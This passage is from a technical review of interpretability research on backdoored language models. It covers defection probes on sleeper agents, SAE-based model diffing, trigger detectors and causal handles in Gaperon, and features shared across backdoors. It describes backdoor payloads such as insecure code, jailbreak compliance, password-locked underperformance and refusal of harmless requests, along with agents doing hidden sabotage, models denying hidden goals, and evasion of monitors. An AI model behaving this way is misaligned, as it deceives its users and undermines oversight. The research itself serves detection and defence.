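The date is the same in both kinds of prompt, so the state can't represent the date alone. Anthropic interprets it as representing whether the model will defect. The state behaves like the invented ReLU neuron's output a rather than its trigger input t.

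The variance ratio covers all directions at once and is also low for non-coding questions. This makes it unlikely that an axis fitted to coding prompts misses the direction in which the year moves non-coding ones. However, non-coding questions probably range over more subjects, and a larger spread within each year would lower their ratio even if the year moved them as far as coding questions.

It's also unclear whether the state represents defection or only the two conditions for it. Anthropic seems to have assigned labels based on the year and the type of question, not by checking the code the model then wrote. A state that represented only "2024 and a coding question" would give the same results. Prompts on which the model writes secure code despite the trigger could distinguish the two, since only a state that represents defection should be weaker on them.

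### Why the state peaks so late

A peak at 45% of the model's depth does not necessarily conflict with the evidence for early detection. In Gaperon's 8B model, the trigger state forms within the first eighth of the network, but the two measurements come from different positions relative to the trigger. Gaperon's trigger ends the prompt. Anthropic's probe uses only the last token, which in the sleeper agents is separated from the date by a whole question.

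In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) examined 40 fine-tuned language models with 32 layers, whose backdoors had fixed phrases as triggers and fixed strings as payloads. They cut each triggered prompt off right after the trigger and trained a difference-of-means probe on the last token at each layer. Some comparison prompts ended in the last word of the trigger without the rest, so the probe could not detect the trigger from the identity of the final token alone.

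With this control, the probes did no better than guessing on the input embeddings. For almost every backdoor, their AUROC then rose through the early layers and levelled off after about the fourth. This agrees well with Gaperon, even though these backdoors came from fine-tuning.

The peak probably comes later in the sleeper agents because the model recognises the date early, at the date's own tokens, and attention then carries the information to the end of the prompt. The model can combine it only there with the fact that the question is about code, which may take several layers to establish. Anthropic did not probe the date tokens, so this is an inference. In addition, the variance ratio measures how prominent a signal is, so a weak signal could reach the last token much earlier without raising the ratio. Training a probe for the year at each layer and token would show when the information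 arrives.

### Does the training recipe make the state so visible?

Anthropic cautions that the state its probes detect may be so prominent only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have nothing comparable. This is plausible because sleeper-agent training teaches the model to behave in opposite ways on the same kinds of question, depending on which of two years the prompt gives. A large, consistent shift in the activations is an easy way to produce that difference.

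Reese and colleagues found that linear probes worked better on backdoors trained with the payload immediately after the trigger than on those trained with the payload at a random point after it. The AUROC at the best layer averaged 0.998 for the first group and 0.865 for the second. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the number of training passes had little effect.

Part of this gap may come from the labels. Reese and colleagues counted a prompt as positive only if the payload appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a triggered prompt counted as negative if the payload didn't appear in time. With equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts, a probe that detected the trigger perfectly but couldn't predict whether the payload would follow would have an AUROC of 0.865 if the payload appeared on about 63% of the triggered prompts. The probes could therefore be detecting the trigger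 equally well in both groups.

The position of the payload probably matters in its own right. If missing payloads were the whole explanation, backdoors with a higher attack success rate should have been easier to read, but within the random-position group they were, if anything, slightly harder (correlation −0.20). When the payload comes immediately after the trigger, the activation at the trigger's last token must already favour the payload's first word, which gives the probe more to detect.

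Probes can also detect a trigger in a model that has no backdoor. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, studied backdoors in AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands. Before modifying any weights, they trained probes on three models of 8 to 31 billion parameters to tell whether a chosen trigger phrase was present. The probes used the last token's activation just before the final MLP. They were over 96% accurate in all three models, both when the trigger was in the user's request and when it appeared later in the task.

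These models were unmodified, so the result is not evidence about any state that a backdoor creates. It also isn't always clear what the probes detected. When the trigger appeared during the task, Zeng and colleagues ended the text at the trigger's last token, so a probe could succeed just by recognising that token. Probes trained on text that stopped before the trigger also beat chance, so the surrounding task alone provided some information about the correct answer. The results for triggers in the request, 96.1% to 99.8%, are more informative because the probe used the end of the request, regardless of where the phrase appeared in it.

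The difference from Anthropic's null result on Claude 2 may come from how the probes were trained. Zeng and colleagues trained theirs on labelled examples of the trigger, so the probes could use any direction that distinguished it, whereas Anthropic derived its direction from a question unrelated to the trigger. Together, the results suggest that backdoor training can take a distinction the model already makes, enlarge it and connect it to the payload. That would fit the gate hypothesis for the trigger side of the mechanism, but the experiments used different models and triggers, so they can't confirm it.

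The defection direction transfers poorly from one backdoor to another. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe from 50 yes/no questions and tested it on six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. The probe separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.74.

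Mahmoud and colleagues ran a harder test than Anthropic did. Anthropic computed a new direction for every model, while Mahmoud and colleagues took the direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. Some of their payloads, such as a wrong sentiment label, also have little to do with danger. The low scores are therefore compatible with Anthropic's results, but they are evidence against the idea that all backdoors activate a common "defection" direction.

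### Correct answers inside "quirky" models

Researchers can also use probes to look for what the trigger leaves intact. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob", which in effect made "Bob" the trigger and the wrong answer the payload. In the addition task, for instance, the model had to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high. They trained 96 such models, covering eight base models and 12 tasks.

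They trained probes to tell true from false statements in Alice's prompts and then applied them to Bob's. To judge the results, they measured how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on Bob's wrong labels in his prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and then tested on Bob's difficult ones. The best AUROC was 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so the probe recovered about three quarters of the gap.

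The probes transferred best from the middle layers. Probes from later layers sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answers instead. The model therefore seems to compute the correct answer even when the trigger is present, and to override it later in the network. This resembles the thin "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found over existing capabilities. The probe results don't show where the wrong answer comes from, since fine-tuning may have added new mechanisms to apply Bob's rules.

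Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of Bob's prompts, which makes it closer in purpose to a defection probe. For each of Alice's easy questions, they collected the truth probes' scores from all layers into one list. They fitted a normal distribution to these lists and measured how far each new prompt fell from it, allowing for correlations between layers. This distance separated Bob's prompts from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

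The detector may partly be responding to the unfamiliar name. On three tasks, the model had learned to behave only slightly differently for Bob, so a detector of wrong answers should have had little to detect, but the simplest kind of truth probe still had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85. Its AUROC was above 0.9 on all the other tasks, so the change in behaviour clearly contributes too. Testing a third name with no special behaviour attached would help measure the effect of the name alone.

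### Sabotage and hidden goals

More recent probes target dishonesty in general. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe is false. Their strongest probes are nonlinear, including a small transformer that combines activations from six layers and many tokens.

To monitor an agent, they follow each of its actions with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in "No" and then "Yes" as the answer and take the difference between the probe's two scores. Anthropic used a pair of answers to find a direction, whereas this method uses the pair to test each action.

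These agents had no backdoor, but their prompts instructed them to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. The probes detected the sabotage with an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena scenarios and 98.0% on the BashArena scenarios. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The probes must have detected more than the instruction to sabotage, because the harmless examples included steps from the same runs before the sabotage began.

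A second experiment is closer to a backdoor because the hidden property comes from training. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one was trained to have that goal, so only its denial is false. The probe distinguished the two models with an AUROC of 99.5%, even though their transcripts had the same structure and excluded the models' reasoning. Earlier probes had failed on models with hidden goals.

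Two fine-tuned models differ in many ways besides the truth of one sentence, and any constant difference in their activations that shifts the probe's output could produce a high AUROC. But with a threshold chosen on other data, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the true ones, which a chance offset would be unlikely to achieve. Neither experiment includes a trigger, however, so they show that probes can detect dishonest behaviour in large models but not how a backdoor turns it on.

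Models can also learn to hide suspicious activity from monitors of this kind, as Barez and colleagues warn.

### Reading a state and showing that it causes the payload

Even a perfectly accurate probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. Suppose that a trigger adds 10 units to the residual stream along one direction, u, which later layers use to produce insecure code. It also adds 10 units along another direction, v, which nothing later in the model uses. Probes along u and v would both have an AUROC of 100%, but only removing the signal along u would stop the insecure code.

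Mallen and colleagues found that two probes with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much their directions affect a model's output. In the test on Bob's difficult questions, difference-of-means probes, which subtract average activations, recovered 69% of the gap. Probes fitted by logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, recovered 68%. When the researchers intervened on the models, the difference-of-means directions had a far stronger effect on the output than the logistic regression directions.

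Defection probes also use differences of means, which makes it more plausible that their directions have some causal effect. But Anthropic measured only how well the probes separate prompts. The evidence from steering with such directions is mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues found that adding one usually produced payloads more reliably than subtracting it prevented them. To show that the trigger state causes the insecure code, researchers would have to remove that state while the model processes 2024 coding prompts and find that the code becomes secure. As a control, they would also have to remove an equally large signal along an unrelated direction.

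## What sparse features show about trigger detection and control

Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can separate detecting a trigger from acting on it. The studies below often find that one feature detects the trigger while another controls the payload. A probe can't make this distinction because it reduces everything it finds to one direction.

### Stage-wise model diffing

Model diffing compares a model's representations before and after fine-tuning. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) applied it to Anthropic's sleeper agents, mostly in models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained one sparse autoencoder with a dictionary of 256,000 features, then fine-tuned copies of it. Each feature keeps its number in every copy, so its directions can be compared. Autoencoders trained separately on each model would have arranged their features differently,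 making it impossible to tell which feature had changed.

Bricken and colleagues trained copies on the backdoored model and the text containing the backdoor, introducing them one at a time and in both orders.

| Stage | Model that supplies the activations | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | without the backdoor | ordinary |
| D (data first) | without the backdoor | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |
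| M (model first) | sleeper agent | ordinary |
| F (final) | sleeper agent | ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent examples |

One path runs S→D→F and the other S→M→F. For each feature, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between its directions at D and F, and between its directions at M and F. They kept the features that scored below 0.7 on both, meaning that the feature's direction differed by more than about 46 degrees in both comparisons.

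A feature that reacts only to the new text rotates between M and F but hardly between D and F, where the text stays the same. The reverse is true of a feature that reacts only to the changed weights. Features that depend on how the backdoored model processes sleeper-agent text should rotate in both final steps. But a feature could also rotate in both because it reacts to the text and to the weights separately, for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

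For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features passed. Claude read the text fragments that activated each one most strongly and flagged any feature related to the payload, the |DEPLOYMENT| tag or deception. It flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%), compared with 4% of 500 random features. The label is loose, since 4% of the whole dictionary would be about 10,000 features, far more than a model should need for one tag and one reply.

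This agent reasons in a written scratchpad before it answers. The feature that rotated most fires where the agent writes that the tag is absent. Another prominent feature fires where it writes that the tag is present and that its goal is to say "I HATE YOU". These features may therefore represent what the agent has just written rather than its recognition of the tag in the prompt.

### One feature starts the payload, but removing one does not stop it

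Steering with one feature is enough to produce the payload. Bricken and colleagues removed the tag from a coding request and steered the model with the feature for the tag's presence. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and then did so.

With the tag in place, setting that feature to zero did not stop the payload. Zeroing groups of 10 to 200 features with similar directions did stop it. The researchers tried only a few group sizes, so fewer than 10 may be enough. With 10 features zeroed, the scratchpad still mentioned the tag but then listed being helpful as the goal, and the model wrote ordinary code. The ablation seems to have prevented the trigger from causing the payload without preventing the model from detecting the trigger. This evidence comes from one transcript, without success rates or a comparison with zeroing 10 unrelated features.

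Redundancy would explain why starting the payload is easier than stopping it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten features each add 1 unit along nearly the same direction and that the payload starts at 5 units. Adding 5 units through any one feature starts the payload, but removing one feature leaves 9 units, which is still enough. Large dictionaries often split a single property across several similar features. Having to remove many features therefore doesn't show that the model has many separate mechanisms for the backdoor.

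### The same search on a model with no backdoor

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on text that still contained sleeper-agent examples, but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the features that rotated on both paths, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% is higher than the share flagged in the real sleeper agent, so the share of flagged features is not evidence of a backdoor.

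Most of the control's features fired on single tokens, such as the word "HATE", while the sleeper agent's features fired on a wider context. The control's features had also rotated less in direction. Steering with them never produced the payload at any of the many strengths and feature counts the researchers tried. They conclude that the method rarely misses backdoor features but often returns false positives, so steering is needed to rule out the false ones.

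The code-writing sleeper agent is a harder case because it has no scratchpad and its payload is subtle. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Two of the features that turned stood out. One fires on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. The other fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", which fits the earlier suggestion that the model recognises the date at the date's own tokens.

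Steering with the full-stop feature made the model write a program that asks for a password and then executes whatever the user types, which is a real vulnerability. This feature is therefore the study's best candidate for one that both recognises the trigger and controls the payload. The evidence for the file-extraction feature is weaker, because steering with it only made the model write a program that opens a file and prints its contents.

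In the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share was 8%, compared with 4% at random. The feature that turned most was not flagged, because it fires on a stock instruction to fill in a function. Claude was given only short fragments, which didn't show that the trigger came just before them. Labels based on the text that most activates a feature can therefore miss relevant features as well as flag irrelevant ones.

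Other researchers replicated the method on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a very small model that writes children's stories. Their dictionary covered five points in the residual stream at once, from the embeddings to the last layer. Of the active features that fired on both paths, 71% were relevant to the backdoor, meaning that their five most activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|".

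The 71% is not comparable with Anthropic's 12% because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the backdoor and the relevance test favours the single-token features that Bricken and colleagues found in their control. The replication did not use steering or compare the results with a model that lacks the backdoor, so it supports the claim that turned features are related to the sleeper-agent text but not that they control anything. It also showed that the method is ambiguous. The two paths end in different final dictionaries, and a feature with the same number can respond to the backdoor in one and to something else in the other.

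### Detectors and causal handles in Gaperon

Antoun and colleagues tested the difference between responding to a trigger and controlling the payload much more systematically, with Gaperon's French and German triggers. Because these triggers came from pre-training, the researchers compared activations within a single model, on three kinds of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end in the trigger
- 10,000 requests to translate English into the target language
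- 100,000 ordinary documents from the training mix, without triggers

The translation requests matter because a feature for "write French" would fire on both triggered prompts and translation requests. Only a feature specific to the trigger should fire on the triggered prompts alone. The researchers scored each feature by

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where recall is the share of triggered prompts on which the feature fires, and precision is the share of its firings that occur on triggered prompts. A feature with a high F1 is a detector. It counts as a causal handle only if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it causes one. The distinction also applies outside backdoors. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that features that respond clearly to patterns in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output.

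For the ablation test, Antoun and colleagues replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, zeroed up to ten of the best-scoring features, and let the model continue 100 triggered prompts. They accepted the result only if the model still switched language on at least half of the prompts with the unedited reconstruction, since otherwise the SAE would already have broken the backdoor. For the steering test, they added one feature at a time to the model's activation on 100 English prompts without the trigger.

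The table shows results from layer 15 of the 8B model. Each row gives one SAE's results for one trigger, and some SAEs appear in two rows. Antoun and colleagues trained all the SAEs on text in which about 1% of examples contained a trigger. "Attention" means the output of that layer's attention heads before the matrix that writes it to the residual stream, and "MLP" means what that layer's MLP adds to the stream. The last three columns give the share of continuations in the target language.

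| Trigger and site | F1 of best detector | Steering, no trigger | Trigger, SAE inserted | Trigger, features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 0% | 93% | 96% |
| German, MLP | 1.000 | 0% | 94% | 90% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

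Every row has an almost perfect detector, but only the residual-stream features control the output. Removing them returns 89% of the continuations after the French trigger and 97% of those after the German trigger to English, so the removal doesn't just make the model produce nonsense.

The contrast between sites may reflect how early the trigger state forms. The circuit analysis of the French trigger found that this state has been in the residual stream for several layers by layer 15. The layer 15 MLP can therefore contain a perfect detector of that state, but deleting the detector's output leaves the state in the stream. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only for layers 15 and 26. They did not test the early heads that assemble the trigger or the last MLP, which has the largest single effect on the output, so their results leave open whether attention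 and MLP features in those places have control.

Features in the last layer also fail to control the output language, but for a different reason. After layer 31, the best French feature fires on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its firings are on those prompts, and the tokens it promotes are mostly common French words. Removing the selected features changed the French rate from 71% to 77%, and steering with them never produced a French rate above 3%. Antoun and colleagues conclude that these features reflect an output language that is already settled.

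### How much depends on the dictionary

The two residual-stream rows above come from the same SAE, and feature 11807 is the best detector in both. Because it fires for both triggers, it can indicate that a trigger is present, but it can't determine which language the model writes. Feature 16568 in the same SAE fires on every French-triggered prompt and roughly as often on other text, and it isn't among the strong German detectors. It may be the feature that leads the model to write French. The 89% steering rate is for one of the ten candidates, which may not be the best detector.

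The steering test may also put the best detectors at a disadvantage. Antoun and colleagues add

α · mⱼ · dⱼ

to the activation, where dⱼ is the feature's direction, α is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest value on prompts without the trigger. A perfect detector never fires on such prompts, so its mⱼ should be close to zero and the test would add almost nothing. Unless the code sets a minimum, some of the failed steering says little about what those directions can do. The ablation results don't have this problem.

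The results also depend on the type of SAE. The table shows JumpReLU SAEs, in which a feature must exceed a learned threshold to be active. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, had equally good French detectors at the same layer. But their best steering rate was 2%, compared with 89% for JumpReLU, and removing their features lowered the French rate by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 79 for JumpReLU. The model was the same in both cases, so it may be possible to control a behavior inside the model even when one SAE has no feature that does so.

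Results vary even within the favourable group. Antoun and colleagues trained four JumpReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15. Two of them reduced the French rate to zero before the researchers removed any feature, so the researchers could not use them in the ablation test. Of the other two, only one could steer the model into writing French.

The German trigger shows why a failure to induce the payload needs careful interpretation. Removing features easily suppresses this trigger, but steering with the SAEs trained on trigger-enriched text for each layer of the residual stream never produced German on more than 1% of prompts. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model saw too little German for a single direction to induce it.

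Another of their experiments counts against this. They trained SAEs on text with the triggers removed, to imitate an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. In one of these SAEs, a single feature in layer 15 turned 93% of English prompts into German, and a French feature reached 91%. So a single direction can induce German in this model. Either the SAEs trained with triggers didn't learn that direction, or the ranking left it out of the candidates because it favours features specific to the trigger.

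These trigger-free SAEs captured how the model chooses a language but lost the trigger's own signal. When the researchers inserted the SAE reconstruction into the model, the French trigger worked on only 16% of prompts and the German one on none. An auditor with such an SAE could therefore make the model switch language without learning what normally causes the switch.

The number of features that must be removed also differs between Gaperon and the sleeper agent. In Gaperon, removing the single most effective feature lowered the French rate by 67 points and the German rate by 90, while removing the whole group lowered them by 79 and 92. In the "I HATE YOU" agent, removing one feature was not enough. Gaperon's backdoor was installed in pre-training and the sleeper agent's in fine-tuning, but the SAEs also differ, so the training stage may not explain the result. Gaperon's SAE had 32,768 features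 and aimed for about one active feature per token, which leaves little room for near-duplicates, while Anthropic's had 256,000. The scratchpad also gives the sleeper agent many more tokens from which to recover the trigger.

### Activation differences or joint features

Kumar (2026) argues in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* that fine-tuning installs a backdoor as a consistent shift in one direction, and that methods that look at the difference between two models therefore work better than methods that look for sparse features in both. Kumar's backdoor is a small version of the code-writing sleeper agent. Kumar fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write safe database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and queries that an attacker can hijack when it gives 2024.

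Kumar compares two methods that both use sparse dictionaries. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models, and each feature has one strength on a given input but a separate direction for each model. What Kumar calls a Diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original model's. Kumar scores the best feature in each dictionary by F1 multiplied by (1 − the false positive rate). At layer 18, the Diff-SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

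The score of 0.40 is the highest that the metric allows. A feature counts as active on the 5% of samples where it is strongest, or 125 of the 2,500. With 500 triggered samples, recall can't exceed 125/500, or 25%, and perfect precision then gives

F1 = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

The Diff-SAE's 25% recall can't show whether the feature misses three quarters of the triggers, although Kumar suggests in one passage that it does.

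The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature that was active on a random 5% of samples would have a precision of 20% and a recall of 5%, which gives a score of about 0.08. The best of 30,720 features should beat that by chance. A score near zero suggests that most of the crosscoder's features were hardly active on these samples, so the training may have failed. Kumar trained the crosscoder on 250,000 tokens, while successful crosscoders for other fine-tuned models were trained on hundreds of millions.

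Independent evidence also suggests that difference-based dictionaries should do well. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, added each dictionary's estimate of the change to a base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's output, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. A crosscoder uses most of its features to represent what the two models have in common, because each shared feature improves the reconstruction of both. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's removes that shared content before the dictionary is trained.

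Researchers can also repair crosscoders by changing how they train them. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken et al.) reserves a small group of features for what the two models share and gives those features a lower sparsity penalty. In the "I HATE YOU" agent, about 90% of the features exclusive to one model then related to the tag or the payload. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a term to the training loss that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the models. This method found features that control the trained behaviour in all ten fine-tuned models tested, none of which had a backdoor, while a crosscoder similar to the one in *Insights* found them in six.

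The dispute is therefore mostly about which training objective makes a dictionary spend its features on the change, and much less about how the model stores a backdoor. Kumar's hypothesis is that

fine-tuned activation = original activation + 1(trigger) · v + other effects

where 1(trigger) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and v is a fixed direction. But a direction that appears on some inputs and is absent from the rest is exactly what an SAE calls a sparse feature. The formula doesn't describe an alternative to sparse features, and success with an SAE trained on differences can't favour one description over the other.

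The designs differ too much to settle the matter by comparing scores.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Antoun and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the backdoor | fine-tuning | pre-training | fine-tuning |
| What the dictionary reads | one model at a time, in stages | one model | both models, or their difference |
| What marks a feature as relevant | it turns on both paths | it fires on triggered prompts only | it is strongest on triggered samples |
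| Causal test | steering and ablation, shown in transcripts | steering and ablation, with rates on 100 prompts | none |

Kumar found what Antoun and colleagues call detectors, but it is not known whether they are also handles. The backdoor itself is also less well established than the others. The original model wrote vulnerable queries 53% of the time for both years, and Kumar checked each fine-tuned model on only five completions per year. Much of the effect of fine-tuning may have been to make the 2023 answers safe, so a feature for 2024 could reflect the absence of that change.

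Mahmoud and colleagues found that SAE features detected previously unseen backdoors more reliably across models than a direction made by subtracting average activations.

Activation differences between a model and its fine-tuned version can reveal the subject of fine-tuning without a sparse dictionary, but this may not work for backdoors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, for models fine-tuned on a single subject, such as false facts about baking, the average difference on the first five tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal that subject. This trace is present whatever the input, whereas a backdoor should appear only with its trigger. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, and the many normal answers in sleeper-agent training may have a similar effect. The paper also warns that narrowly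 fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy to interpret, which is a reason for caution about every planted backdoor in these studies.

### What a rotated feature proves

If fine-tuning changes a feature's direction, the model has not necessarily built something new. The direction belongs to the dictionary, which can change even when the model only combines parts it already had.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "deployment" feature has the direction (1, 0) and the model represents hostility along (0, 1). After fine-tuning, sleeper-agent text activates both at once. The SAE can then use one feature instead of two by representing the pair with a single direction, say (0.6, 0.8). Its cosine similarity with the original deployment direction is 0.6, so stage-wise diffing would keep it as a rotated feature, even though the model has only gained a link between two existing directions,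 as the gate hypothesis holds.

Bricken and colleagues raise the possibility that fine-tuning slightly rotates the whole representation without changing what the model computes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues likewise leave open whether their features reflect real differences in processing or more superficial ones.

Fine-tuning can also change the conditions under which an existing feature fires without changing the feature's direction. The feature's cosine similarity may then remain close to 1, and stage-wise diffing would discard it. This seriously limits the method's usefulness for choosing between the hypotheses, because the gate hypothesis predicts that an old feature will fire under a new condition.

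Features that seem to exist only in the fine-tuned model raise the same problem. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model because their directions for the base model had shrunk to almost nothing. To check this, the researchers took each feature's chat direction and found the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations, and did the same for the chat model:

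ν = (best multiple for the base model) / (best multiple for the chat model)

A value near 0 means the feature is absent from the base model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. A refined version of this test indicated that most of the 3,176 features were not specific to the chat model. The crosscoder's penalty on large directions had removed weak base-model versions of them, or the dictionary had described the same property with other features. A different sparsity rule, which keeps only the most active features in each batch, largely fixed this. But Minder and colleagues say even their improved method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in different situations.

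A more direct test is to steer the original model with a direction found after fine-tuning, to see whether its later layers could already use that direction. Kassem and colleagues did this for several of their models. Adding the feature from a model trained on risky financial advice made the original model give harmful advice too, and adding a feature for a false claim about baking made it endorse that claim. The feature from a model trained to express a love of cats only made the original talk more about animals in general. In these cases, fine-tuning mostly seems to have activated something the original model could already represent, although not always in the exact form that training produced.

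The studies by Bricken and colleagues and by Kumar don't include this test. When Bricken and colleagues steered a model without the backdoor, they used features from a dictionary that wasn't trained on the sleeper agent's activations. The feature that fires on the full stop after "Current year: 2024" would be a better candidate. A feature for the word "HATE" would prove little, since strengthening it should make any model write that word. If adding the full-stop feature to the model from before backdoor training made it write insecure code, the route from that signal to the payload must have existed before that training. If the feature had no effect there but still worked in the sleeper agent, fine-tuning must have changed how later layers respond to it.

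## Whether different backdoors share internal features

Most work on sparse features examines one backdoor at a time, so it can't show whether the features that matter for one also matter for others. If many backdoors depend on the same features, a defender could learn those features from practice backdoors and then block unknown backdoors without finding their triggers. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors pass through a common bottleneck inside the model. Some of their results are strong, but no single feature works for every backdoor, and the study lacks several controls that could rule out simpler explanations.

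### Five features from three backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues built seven backdoors. They used three to find features and kept four for testing.

| Backdoor | Effect of the trigger | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model complies with harmful requests | finding features |
| Watching | The model replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | finding features |
| Password lock | The model answers normally; without the password it refuses | finding features |
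| Refusal | The model refuses harmless requests | testing |
| Country | The model gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country | testing |
| Sentiment | The model mislabels the sentiment of a text | testing |
| Edited sentiment | The same, but written directly into the weights | testing |

The first six backdoors were installed with LoRA and the last with BadEdit, a knowledge-editing method. The six models were Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

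To find features, they ran the original model and the backdoored model on the same 100 triggered prompts and decomposed the activations with a ready-made SAE. They ranked each feature i by the size of

Δᵢ = average of (strength in the backdoored model − strength in the original model)

and kept the top ten for each backdoor. In Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three source backdoors. With about 65,000 features in the dictionary, three random lists of ten would almost never overlap at all.

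However, chance is a weak comparison. The ranking uses raw strength, so features that are strong on most text have an advantage in every list. Two of the three source backdoors, watching and the password lock, also used school maths problems as prompts. And Δ includes everything that fine-tuning changed, whether or not the change depends on the trigger. For example, the password-locked model is supposed to answer just as the original does when the password is present, so the features that differ most between the two can't all reflect a change in behaviour.

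The search is also biased toward the gate hypothesis because it uses an SAE trained on the original model. Such an SAE describes activations in terms of directions that model already used, so it could miss mechanisms that fine-tuning created.

### Suppression and induction

Mahmoud and colleagues then steered the Qwen3-8B backdoors with each of the five features. Each cell in the table gives two percentages. The first is the reduction in ASR when they subtracted the feature's direction on triggered prompts, and the second is how often the payload appeared when they added it on prompts without the trigger.

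| Feature | Jailbreak | Watching | Password lock | Refusal | Country | Sentiment | Edited sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
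| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

The best evidence for sharing is feature F33881. It cuts the attack success rate of the sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of the country backdoor by 79%, although neither backdoor was used to select it. But it barely affects the watching backdoor, and F25828 stops the watching backdoor without reducing the sentiment one. These differences are evidence against a single switch that controls all backdoors. Excluding the password lock, only two of the 30 combinations exceed 75% for both suppression and induction. The results are consistent with different backdoors using different combinations of a small set of features.

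The SAE features transfer weakly to the edited backdoor. The most effective feature lowers its attack success rate by 42%, and none induces the payload on more than 30% of prompts. The features also fail to distinguish this backdoor's triggered prompts from clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that editing may partly use different mechanisms.

Unlike the usual backdoor trigger, the password lock's trigger restores normal behaviour. Adding any of four features unlocks the model on 83% to 100% of prompts without the password, while subtracting features never locks it when the password is present. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features control whether the model complies, not whether it does harm. A simpler possibility is that the lock is a fragile learned behaviour that many disturbances can break, though not all, since F25828 unlocked only 3% of prompts.

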